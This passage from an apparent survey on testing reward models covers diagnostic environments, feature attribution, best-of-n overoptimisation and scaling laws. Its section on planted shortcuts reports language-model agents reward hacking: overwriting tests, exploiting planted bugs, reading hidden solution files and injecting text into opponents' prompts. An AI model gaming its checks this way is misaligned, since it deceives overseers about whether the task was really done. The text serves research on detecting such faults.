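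To find the features responsible for inflated scores, the researchers need a few hundred answers that they already know scored too high. They flag a feature if it raises the scores of these answers and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above normal. Suppose restating the question normally adds 0.1 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 in these answers. The researchers would flag it because 0.7 is three standard deviations above normal. If relevance normally adds 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds 2.2 in these answers, they would not flag it. It contributes more to the score, but its contribution is only 0.4 standard deviations above normal.

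Beigi and colleagues flagged 22 features in a model that wrote needlessly long answers and 19 in one that refused harmless requests. They then tested whether these features could identify the inflated answer when it was paired with an ordinary one. The features made a larger contribution for the inflated answer in 86 to 91 per cent of pairs. The policy's training reward scored the inflated answer higher in 68 to 72 per cent, and simple rules, such as choosing the longer answer, were right in 58 to 79 per cent.

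The names of the features are less reliable. GPT-4o described the features for long answers as elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. But it based each description on passages from the inflated answers, which the researchers had chosen for their excessive length, so almost any feature might have looked like padding.

Retraining provides better evidence about the features as a group. When the researchers continued training the over-cautious model with a penalty on the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. The features therefore seem to have encouraged needless refusals. The method still can't find a fault that nobody suspects, because it has to start with known examples.

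### Searching for biases automatically

Many tests for bias start with a list of features that a reward model might wrongly favour. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, covers length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. A reward model that favours a feature not on the list would pass.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with the reward model's scores instead. The researchers took 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and generated possible explanations for each preference. They used counterfactuals to filter out bad explanations and merged the rest into six biases that a policy might exploit. These biases are more specific than labels such as "length", so it is easier to write new answers that test them. The researchers also retrained reward models on data built from the biases, which made the models less sensitive to superficial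 cues.

Fifty pairs are enough to find common biases but not rare ones. A bias that affects one pair in a hundred has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. The search can also miss biases towards kinds of text that no sampled answer contains, and a policy may produce such text during training.

### Explanations that only look right

People can easily read too much into a saliency map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 published claims about game-playing agents that used saliency maps as evidence, only three of which had any further experimental support.

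They then tested some typical claims by changing the game. In Breakout, a saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim the ball through such gaps. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or reflected the scene, the highlighting did not consistently follow the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the score display. Different changes to the displayed score made the agent play worse by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them.

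Their experiments concern policies, but the same objection applies to reward models, because several explanations can fit the same map. Labels for autoencoder features raise a similar problem. *SparseRM* (2025) lists ten features of a language model that help distinguish truthful answers from false ones. Four have labels related to judging whether a statement is correct. The paper takes this as evidence that the model has an internal mechanism for such judgements, although another of the ten has a label about joking and pranks.

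The table shows how researchers tested the main claims in this section.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grid-world reward depends on visible goal blocks | Adding and removing blocks | Confirmed |
| The Seaquest reward depends on the score display | Removing the display | Confirmed, but the policy still learned |
| A reward for joint speed made the Reacher arm spin | Refitting without any of the eight irrelevant inputs | Supported, but not for speed alone |
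| The Feeding reward uses signed offset instead of distance | None beyond the map, the training data and the robot's behaviour | Plausible |
| A few features carry the effect of the trigger word | Suppressing them | Confirmed |
| The flagged features encourage needless refusals | Penalising them in further training | Supported for the group |
| SparseRM's features judge correctness | None beyond the labels | Open |

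The Feeding claim is more credible than most untested ones, because the robot did move the spoon behind the patient's head, as we would expect from the map. It would also be easy to test directly. An engineer could take one recorded state, move the spoon from the front of the mouth to the back with every other input fixed, and check whether the score keeps rising.

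## Diagnostic environments

A *diagnostic environment* is a small task with a known true reward, designed so that a learning method with a particular suspected fault will do badly. It tests the method as a whole, whereas moving the spoon from the front of the patient's mouth to the back would test one suspicion about a single reward model.

Programmers do much the same with unit tests. A programmer writing a route planner may check that the distance from a place to itself is 0. The check takes a fraction of a second, and if it fails, the mistake can be in only a few places. But if the planner sends a van the wrong way across a city, the mistake could be in the map, the traffic data or any part of the program.

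Freire and colleagues built DERAIL, the suite of small test worlds from section 3, because the complex simulated tasks usually used to test reward learning are slow and give unreliable results, and a low score on them doesn't show what went wrong. Tien and colleagues, for example, had to repeat their robot experiments with different inputs, labels and network sizes to find out why the policies failed.

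### The DERAIL tasks

The suite follows three design rules:

- *Isolation*: each task tests one ability or one common fault, so a failure shows what needs fixing.
- *Parsimony*: each task is as simple as possible, so it suits many algorithms and runs fast enough to repeat with many seeds.
- *Coverage*: the suite as a whole tests many different things.

A single task can't both isolate one problem and cover many, so broad coverage requires many tasks. DERAIL has ten, and the table describes six of them.

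| Task | Layout | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A safe route leads to the goal in two moves. A risky move leads straight to the goal or into a trap, with equal chance | 1 at the goal, −100 in the trap |
| EarlyTerm+ | The agent moves back and forth between two states for up to ten moves, or leaves early through an exit | +1 everywhere |
| EarlyTerm− | The same | −1 everywhere |
| NoisyObs | A 5-by-5 grid. The agent sees its two coordinates and 20 random numbers | 1 for each step at the centre |
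| Branching | Ten forks in a row with two choices each. A wrong choice leads to a dead end | 1 at the end of the right path |
| InitShift | A path that forks twice. The expert starts before the first fork, and the learner starts on its left branch | 2 at the expert's destination; 1 and −1 at the two places the learner can reach |

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm on these tasks with 15 seeds and mostly default settings. They trained the methods that learn from demonstrations on runs by an optimal expert. For preference learning, they used an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' loop and trained it on labels computed from the true reward.

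### Luck and early endings

In RiskyPath, the goal gives a reward of 1 and the trap gives −100. The task lasts five moves, and an agent that reaches the goal or the trap stays there until the end, collecting its reward after every move. The safe route returns 4. The risky move is equally likely to lead to the goal or the trap, so it returns either 5 or −500, for an average of −247.5. The risky move therefore has the highest possible return but a much lower average than the safe route.

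RiskyPath exposes methods that treat a lucky outcome as something the agent chose, as the maximum entropy formula from section 3 does. By that formula, the lucky short cut should be e⁵/e⁴, or about 2.7, times as common as the safe route. As expected, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning did badly on this test, and the later causal version did well.

The EarlyTerm tasks test whether a method is biased toward long or short runs. In EarlyTerm+ the agent should keep moving until time runs out, and in EarlyTerm− it should leave as soon as possible. A learned reward that is positive everywhere makes the agent stay in both tasks, and one that is negative everywhere makes it leave in both. With either reward, the agent gets a perfect score on one task and fails the other, so an engineer needs to run both.

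Freire and colleagues found this bias in three implementations of GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), an older relative of AIRL. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse. The bias is easy to introduce. The discriminator's output D is a probability, so a reward of log D is never positive and a reward of −log(1 − D) is never negative. In a larger task where a good agent survives for a long time, the second reward would make the method look better than it is.

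Preference learning had a different problem here. The implementation compared clips of equal length, which all have the same true reward in these tasks, so the labels contained no information and the reward network kept its random starting values. Depending on the seed, the agent matched the expert or did no better than chance. As noted in Section 3, comparisons between clips of equal length do not fix the reward's zero point. This is harmless when all runs have the same length, but here the zero point determines whether the agent should stay or leave.

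### Noise, forks and a new starting point

In NoisyObs, a learner must find the two of its 22 inputs that matter. The other 20 are random numbers that correlate with the true reward only by chance, so the task tests whether a method overfits to irrelevant inputs, not whether it relies on a misleading one.

Preference learning gave odd results on a 7-by-7 grid with 24 seeds. More noise lowered the best returns and made the results more consistent, and the average return was higher with 50 random inputs than with 5 or 500. Freire and colleagues suspect that some randomness keeps the agent from settling on one kind of behaviour too early, which gives the judge more varied runs to compare. If so, the task does not fully isolate one ability, because adding noise also changes how much the agent explores.

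Branching tests exploration directly. An agent that chooses at random takes the right path an average of once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) runs. Every other run has a return of 0, so comparing two of them gives the reward model no information. Methods that learn from demonstrations mostly did well because the expert demonstrations include the path. Preference learning did worse because the agent had to find the path several times before the learned reward changed much. An agent that kept choosing at random would complete the path about 49 times in 500,000 steps. But the agent trains on the reward model's early estimates, so it may settle on a dead end long before 500,000 steps.

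InitShift reverses this result. The expert turns right at both forks, but the learner starts on the left branch and must turn left once more to earn 1 instead of −1. The demonstrations never show this choice. Methods that learned a reward for states alone did about as well as chance, while those whose reward also depended on the action did worse, because turning right always accompanied success in the demonstrations. This is a simple example of reward misidentification, and more demonstrations by the same expert would not reveal it. Preference learning solved the task easily by comparing runs from the learner's own starting point.

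The scores depend on the implementation as well as the method. One implementation of AIRL nearly matched the expert at tracing a curve, while another did worse than acting at random. Freire and colleagues also didn't tune the methods, so a low score may reflect poor default settings.

### Three changes to the preference loop

Freire and colleagues then used the suite to improve the preference-learning program. They suspected that its results varied so much between seeds because the compared runs were too alike. If the agent happens to reach a good state for the first time, the reward model's prediction there is more or less random, and probably lower than for moderately good states the agent has already visited. The agent then learns to avoid the new state, so the reward model never gets the comparisons that would correct its prediction.

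They tried three ways to make the compared runs more varied. The simplest was to train the policy more slowly, so its behaviour stayed random for longer. This improved returns on Branching only modestly.

Another change was to replace the policy's choice with a random action 10 per cent of the time when recording runs for comparison. On Branching, a random action differs from the policy's choice half the time, so a policy that is wrong at only one of the ten forks would complete the path in about 3 per cent of these runs (0.05 × 0.95⁹). Without the random actions, it would never complete the path. This change gave the most stable results. Returns were higher on Branching and on a task of comparing the sums of two lists of 25 numbers, and similar or higher on all the other tasks.

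The last change gave the agent a bonus for states and actions that had seldom appeared in comparisons. This also helped on Branching and the list tasks. But the agent did badly at tracing a curve and at walking to a goal in a large grid, probably because there were so many unfamiliar states that it kept exploring instead of doing the task.

The small tasks show the bonus's benefit and its drawback separately. In a single large task, the two would have been hard to separate because both affect the same score. However, Freire and colleagues tested the changes only on their own suite, so it is not known whether the random actions would help as much on a simulated robot.

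### A cue that looks like success

DERAIL's random inputs have no real connection with the reward. In Chen and colleagues' Confusing Minigrid benchmark, whose grid worlds appeared in section 4, an irrelevant feature does predict success in the training data. An agent moves around a small grid to reach a goal, reach a door or fetch a key.

In three of the six tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In a run where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water is calm only at the goal, so calm water predicts the reward. But the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. The training and test environments are identical in these tasks, and the correlation breaks because the trained policy calms the water away from the goal, much as the Reacher arm broke a correlation by spinning far from the target.

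The other three tasks change the environment. In 90 per cent of training layouts, an irrelevant property of the goal, such as its position or colour, has the same value, but in the test that property can take any value. The table shows the true returns of policies trained with a standard preference-learning method, over five seeds.

| Task | Cue in the training data | Mean return | Standard deviation |
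|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | Calm water | 12.90 | 8.20 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.17 | 6.56 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.70 | 12.83 |
| Lava, goal moves | The goal's usual position | 3.51 | 1.26 |
| Go to a door | Door in the upper wall | 1.58 | 0.31 |
| Fetch a key | Yellow key | 10.60 | 2.85 |

The standard deviations for the water tasks are very large because some seeds learned the right goal and others learned the cue. In a further set of 25 runs, Chen and colleagues counted a run as failed if the final policy's average return was 10 or less. The standard method failed in 6 of the 25, as did a version that chose which pairs to label by how informative each answer was expected to be. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 45 per cent.

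The data were deliberately one-sided, with low-return trajectories making up at most 10 per cent, as they might where failures are expensive. The trajectories came from a nearly random policy, a policy of intermediate skill and an expert. Some runs still failed with 900 labelled pairs instead of the usual 300, and it took 1,500 to make the results as consistent as those of IMPEC, Chen and colleagues' own method. The extra data probably helped because a few trajectories stop away from the goal, and a larger sample contains more of them. When the cue and the goal always occur together in the data, as with colour and size in section 4, extra pairs can't help in this way.

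### A recipe for a new test

An engineer can build a test like this for any suspected cue. Suppose we add a lamp to the spoon example from section 4 and suspect that a reward model will learn to reward the light instead of the spoon's position.

1. Choose one cue that the true reward doesn't depend on, such as the lamp.
2. Create training data in which the cue goes with a high true reward. Here the lamp lights up whenever the spoon is at the mouth.
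3. Fit the reward model and check that its held-out accuracy is high, as the definition of misidentification requires.
4. Separate the cue from the true reward and leave everything else unchanged. For example, give the agent a button that turns on the lamp wherever the spoon is.
5. Train one policy on the learned reward, one on the true reward, and one on a reward fitted to similar data without the cue.
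6. Repeat with many seeds and compare the true returns.

If the spoon starts at −3 and the agent has ten moves, going to the mouth and staying there gives a true return of −3. An agent that has learned a reward for the light may press the button and stay put, for a true return of −30.

The additional policies in step 5 rule out other explanations. If the policy trained on the true reward also fails, the task is too hard for the optimiser. If the policy trained without the cue fails, something other than the cue is wrong with the reward learning. Returns alone can't separate these explanations in the door task in Confusing Minigrid, where all four methods had returns between 1.5 and 1.7. They may all have learned the door's usual position, or the task may have been too hard for any of them.

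The engineer also has to decide whether to break the link or reverse it. If the lamp lights at random in the test, a reward model that relies on it will score at chance, and so will one that learned nothing. Reversing the link distinguishes them, because the model that relies on the lamp will then score below chance. Hwang and colleagues reversed the link by swapping the colours of their cubes, which pushed one model's accuracy well below chance. They then used the learned rewards to score recorded runs and trained policies on those scores, so their test covers both the reward model and the resulting behaviour.

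*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) measures reliance on a cue with a simple difference. It uses multiple-choice questions in which the style of the options may give away the answer. A neutral version of the test removes the difference in style, and an adversarial version gives the telling style to a wrong option. The measure is

gap = accuracy on the neutral version − accuracy on the adversarial version

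Suppose a policy trained on data with the cue scores 70 per cent on the neutral version and 55 per cent on the adversarial one, while a control policy trained without the cue scores 70 and 65. The adversarial options lower the control's score by 5 points even though it never trained with the cue, so only about 10 of the first policy's 15-point drop are due to training with the cue.

Testing only a few seeds can miss a failure. If a method learns the cue in 24 per cent of runs, as in the 25 runs above, five seeds have a 25 per cent chance of all avoiding it. With 15 seeds the chance is below 2 per cent. Reporting how many seeds failed is also better than reporting only an average, which can make a few complete failures look like slightly worse performance across all seeds.

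### Planted shortcuts for language-model agents

Researchers have recently built many environments with planted shortcuts for language-model agents. Most test the agent rather than a learned reward. In these, a program or the game's own rules compute the reward, and researchers check whether the agent earns it in a way the designer didn't intend.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to 21 text games. In some games, a hidden file contains the solution. In others, the agent can find a planted bug by reading the game's source code. For example, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle accepts a large disc on top of a smaller one. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. The researchers know where each shortcut is, so a program can detect its use without a person or another language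 model judging the agent's behaviour.

Across 12 language models, an average of 17.2 per cent of trajectories used a shortcut. The rate was 34.8 per cent for planted bugs but 3.8 per cent for inserting text. A model's rate for one kind of shortcut poorly predicted its rate for another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the hidden solution in 1.8 per cent of trajectories and a planted bug in 36 per cent. Rates generally rose as the games got harder. Telling models in the prompt not to use shortcuts lowered the rates, but not to zero.

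The prompts for the main comparison gave the game's rules but didn't forbid the agent to read other files, so it's debatable whether opening one is cheating. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. A low rate of shortcut use can also mean that a model is too weak to find the shortcut. Gemma 4 31B used shortcuts about as rarely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (9.0 and 9.5 per cent on average), but it won a much smaller share of the games it played without them (39.6 against 58.3 per cent).

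Other environments make the shortcut available during training. *SimHack* (2026) uses about a thousand programming problems in which a model can get a high reward by overwriting the tests, and a similar set in which it can write code that works only for the visible examples. The second set has ten seeds per model, enough to see how much the start of this behaviour varies between seeds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks with tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, exploited shortcuts substantially more often, although this is only one pair of models.

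Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the recipe in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code is useful. In one experiment, every factual question began with an irrelevant tag that looked like a web index number. When they then gave the agent school-level mathematics problems, it searched the web in 40.1 per cent of those with the tag and 0.9 per cent of those without it. Its accuracy hardly differed (83.0 against 84.4 per cent), so a test of final answers would have missed this behaviour.

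The reward in this experiment depended only on whether the final answer was correct. It was therefore a sound measure of the answers, and the policy learned the wrong reason for using a tool, as in the cases of goal misgeneralisation in section 1. The results still suggest two precautions for anyone testing a reward model:

- The strength of the link matters. With another cue, an instruction to put the answer inside tags, the tag raised searches on hard mathematics problems by 21.7 percentage points when it always went with factual questions in training, by 11.7 at 80 per cent and not at all at 70 per cent. A test at one strength could therefore give a misleading result.
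- The agent has to learn the task. Tags that suggested programming, attached to the mathematics problems, had little effect, apparently because the agent made almost no progress on those problems. A method can pass a test of this kind because it has learned too little to be misled.

Each condition had only one training run, so the apparent threshold between 70 and 80 per cent could be partly chance.

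*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trains language models with and without access to loopholes, some in the prompt and some in the reward model. To check whether an answer relied on a loophole in the reward model, the researchers score it again with a version that lacks the loophole. If the answer loses its reward, it depended on the loophole. Because the researchers planted the flaw, the experiment shows how an agent exploits a flawed reward, but not how fitting a reward to data produces one.

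For text reward models, the closest equivalent to Confusing Minigrid is the experiment in section 5 that added a stock opening phrase to most of the preferred answers. To complete the procedure, an engineer would train a policy on that reward model and count how often the policy opens with the phrase while its answers get worse.

### Do small worlds predict large ones?

A method's behaviour in a grid with a few dozen squares may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a large system. The reward network in Confusing Minigrid starts with random weights and no knowledge of water or goals. A reward model built on a large language model starts with a great deal of relevant knowledge and might never confuse the two. It may also have faults that no grid world can reveal, such as a preference for text written by models from its own family. Designers of such tests often accept part of this objection.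 *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lets a model rewrite the program that marks its answers. The stated purpose of this setup is to make exploitation easy to observe, not to imitate a typical production system.

The usual reply is that failing a test can be informative even if passing it isn't. A method that can't choose the safe route in RiskyPath handles randomness incorrectly, and adding more states won't correct the error.

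How far this reply holds depends on the cause of the failure. Demonstrations that never show a choice contain no information about it, whether the environment is a seven-state tree or a city, so the failure on InitShift should carry over to larger tasks unless the method has another source of information. A reward that is always positive will favour long runs in a task of any size. The failure on Branching is less general because it comes from searching blindly among 1,024 paths, and an agent with prior knowledge may not search blindly. Learning the ripple cue is probably in between. It depends on which feature is easier for the network to learn, and pretraining could change that in either direction.

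Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, give some evidence that old toy problems still matter. They converted *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of small environments, into text. In one environment, the agent is meant to go round a track but is rewarded for stepping onto arrows. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, moved back and forth over a single arrow. When the researchers trained smaller open models by reinforcement learning, the reward the models could observe rose, but the hidden reward for the intended behaviour did not improve.

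This shows that much larger networks can fail in the same small worlds, but not that failures there predict failures elsewhere. The result is partly due to the prompts, which left out the goal of each task. When the prompt told one of the Qwen models to complete laps, its hidden reward on the track rose from −9.06 to 21.96, out of a maximum of about 45.

The same study shows that an agent can pass a test while misunderstanding it. In another environment, which tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, a second Qwen model got an almost perfect hidden reward, but its written reasoning revealed that it had mistaken the square that switches it off for an object to collect. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models learned to exploit a loophole that the training prompt described, and did so nearly every time. When the researchers removed the description, the same trained models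 almost stopped, so a test that used only the second prompt would have passed both models.

A better answer to the objection would be to run many methods on both small and large tasks and check whether the same methods fail on both. Malik and colleagues did this for text benchmarks and found that a good score predicted how well a reward model performed in one use but not in the other. Freire and colleagues report no such comparison for their suite, and neither do Chen and colleagues. Until someone makes one, the best argument for these tests is that they are quick to run. Training a standard method on one of the simpler Confusing Minigrid tasks takes about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor, so an engineer can find a fault, change the method and test it again on the same day.

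## Trial optimisation before full training

The most direct test of a reward model is to optimise against it on a small scale and have a better judge score the result. In a simulator, the judge is the true reward. For mathematics, it can be a program that checks the final answer, and for open-ended text, it can be people or a much larger reward model. The engineer records both the reward model's score and the judge's score as optimisation gets stronger.

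If the learned score keeps rising while the judge's score falls, the run has reached *overoptimisation*. The learned score alone is no evidence of success. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, while true quality improves for a time and then often gets worse. Held-out accuracy doesn't show when this will happen, since reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies, as section 5 and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) report.

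### False alarms and misses

A trial can make a sound reward model look faulty, because a robot that falls over due to poor training looks much like one whose reward model rewards falling.

A trial can also pass a bad reward model because it covers only the behaviour that the run reaches. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic rewards for language models, most of them computed by programs or language-model judges. In the training runs it lists, the reward diverged from the true reward at around step 250 with a logic checker and around step 450 with a fine-tuned judge, so a 200-step trial would probably have passed both. With another judge, 5 out of 10 seeds collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. At that rate, a single trial run would miss the fault half the time, and three runs would all miss it one time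 in eight.

The trial policy may also be too weak to find the error. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 per cent when a stronger model wrote them. They suspect that tests on fixed sets of answers understate how often a policy finds errors it can exploit, but add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

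The trial can also miss an error in the reward model if the judge is a larger reward model with the same error, because both scores will then rise together. Section 6 describes this risk.

### Reward error or optimiser failure

When a trial ends badly, the engineer can test whether the reward model caused the failure by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy known to behave well. Section 1 described the basic check, which scores both policies with the learned reward. Scoring them with the true reward too confirms that the reference is better. The table gives Tien and colleagues' results for Reacher, the reaching task from section 4, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. They trained their reference policies directly on the true reward.

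| Task and number of training pairs | Learned return, trial policy | Learned return, reference | True return, trial policy | True return, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 52,326 | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 3,447 |
| HalfCheetah, 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 | 3,447 |
| HalfCheetah, 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

In Reacher, the learned reward puts the bad policy far above the good one, so a better optimiser would not have helped. The HalfCheetah policy in the last row also did badly, but the learned reward correctly ranks it below the reference policy, with returns of 191 and 816. The optimiser failed to find behaviour with about four times the learned return. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the reinforcement learning, and expect that longer training with better settings would produce a good policy from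 this reward model.

Of the three HalfCheetah reward models, only the one fitted to the largest dataset clearly ranks the two policies correctly. The model fitted to the smallest dataset has a real reward error, and the one fitted to the medium dataset rates the two policies almost equally, which is weak evidence either way. The true returns alone would have been misleading. The trial policy's true return fell from 2,968 with the medium dataset to 1,237 with the large one, and an engineer might have concluded that the extra data had made the reward model worse.

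The learned returns are comparable only within a row because each reward model has its own scale. The same HalfCheetah reference scores 1,101, 676 and 816 under the three models.

An optimiser failure doesn't show that the reward model is correct (section 1), so the engineer has to fix the optimiser and rerun the trial. Outside a simulator, recordings of a skilled person or expert-written answers can serve as the reference, and the judge can replace the true reward.

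### Best-of-n sampling

The trial that takes the fewest resources is best-of-n sampling (section 5), which involves no training, so the optimiser can't get stuck. The reward model picks one of n attempts by the existing policy, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. The engineer can collect one large pool of attempts, have the judge score them all, and use random subsets to estimate the result for every smaller n.

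The KL divergence from section 4 measures how far this selection moves the behaviour away from the original policy. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the divergence by ranking all possible attempts by learned score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single attempt is equally likely to have any rank, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of n attempts has rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average, over best-of-n attempts, of the logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

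The spoon example from section 4 shows what happens as n grows. The learned reward is x and the true reward is −|x|. Suppose 95 per cent of the policy's attempts end at one of the five positions from −4 to 0, each equally likely, and the other 5 per cent end at +3, behind the patient's head.

| n | Divergence by the formula | Mean learned score | Mean true score | Picks behind the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
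| 1 | 0 | −1.75 | −2.05 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.10 | −1.02 | 19% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.67 | −1.69 | 56% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.89 | −2.89 | 96% |

The formula assumes that no two attempts have the same score. When scores tie, it gives an upper limit on the divergence. The actual divergence here at n = 64 is 2.79.

With four attempts (n = 4), the reward model mostly rejects those that stop well short of the mouth. With 16, more than half of the sets contain an attempt that ends behind the head, and the reward model always picks it. By n = 64, selecting this way gives a worse result than not selecting. The true score is highest at n = 5, where it averages −1.00. In a trial that stopped at n = 4, both the reward model's score and the true score would still be rising, so the reward model would pass.

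Detecting rarer errors requires a larger n. If only one attempt in 2,000 ended behind the head, a set of 64 would include such an attempt about 3 per cent of the time. If the policy never went there, no value of n would reveal the error. Reinforcement learning could still lead the policy there, because each update starts from behaviour that earlier updates have changed.

### The gold-model experiments

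Measuring these curves with human judges takes many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90 per cent of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold one.

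The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. By the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Larger reward models and more data improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance.

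Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point of learned score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality rises more slowly than the learned score but doesn't fall. Noise with a different distribution could still produce a fall, but Gao and colleagues attribute this one mainly to answers unlike any in the training data, where a learned relation such as "longer is better" no longer holds. It is therefore normal in a trial for the judge's score to rise more slowly than the learned score, but a fall in the judge's score suggests a systematic error.

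The researchers also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so knowing a safe divergence for one method does little to predict a safe divergence for the other. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against learned score. This supports using best-of-n to preview training with less compute, although the Llama-based reward models in section 5 did well at choosing among 16 answers and badly in training. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which gives some support for running trials with a small policy, but two sizes are limited evidence.

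Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, produces similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these results, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Picking the highest-scoring answer similarly favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. They describe four possible patterns in the true score as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a trial that stopped too early would give a false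 alarm.

They also present a proof that the curve turns at most once, whatever the true reward. This is certain only if true quality itself turns at most once as the learned score increases, as it does in the original example. Otherwise, a true score that has risen and begun to fall may recover. In the spoon example, suppose one attempt in 1,000 stops at the mouth and, by some quirk of the network, gets a learned score of 10. The true score still peaks early and drops to about −2.7 at n = 64, but it climbs back to almost 0 by n = 5,000, when nearly every set contains one of these attempts.

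How far an engineer can safely optimise also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They derive a limit on the true gain that grows as

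√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence. Their model treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws beats the average by at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations. Beyond that point, further optimisation has no more information to use.

In the experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, this form explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, while growth as ln M explained 99.0 per cent and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1 per cent, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. By the same theory, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful divergence by at most about 2.3, which corresponds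 to ten times as many attempts in best-of-n. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show what happens in reinforcement learning.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new comparisons from the latest policy, labelled them with a gold model, refitted the reward model and trained the policy again. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth in every version they tried. Engineers therefore need to repeat the trial optimisation each time they retrain a reward model, since the new model may have errors that the old one did not.

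### Which warning signs work

Engineers would like to notice overoptimisation without running a judge at every step. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, advises watching the run's own statistics. It claims that most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, including a jump in divergence, a loss of variety in the policy's output and a collapse in the spread of rewards. But the guide says that a jump in divergence can mean either an exploited reward or unstable training. A collapse in the spread means the policy has little left to learn from, which can happen even with a perfect reward.

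Divergence is most useful for comparing runs of the same kind. If a trial's true score peaked at a certain divergence, that value is a sensible limit for a similar run. But divergence is a poor measure of harm, because a policy can change a lot without affecting quality, or change slightly and do serious damage. In the robot experiments, worse policies had often moved further from the reward model's training data, but not always. With the largest Reacher dataset, Tien and colleagues measured a slightly lower divergence for the random teacher's labels (6.7) than for perfect ones (7.4), although noisy labels generally made policies worse.

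Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can't reveal an error that they all share, as section 3 explained. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much this matters. Suppose there are J models whose errors each have variance σ² and correlate with one another by ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

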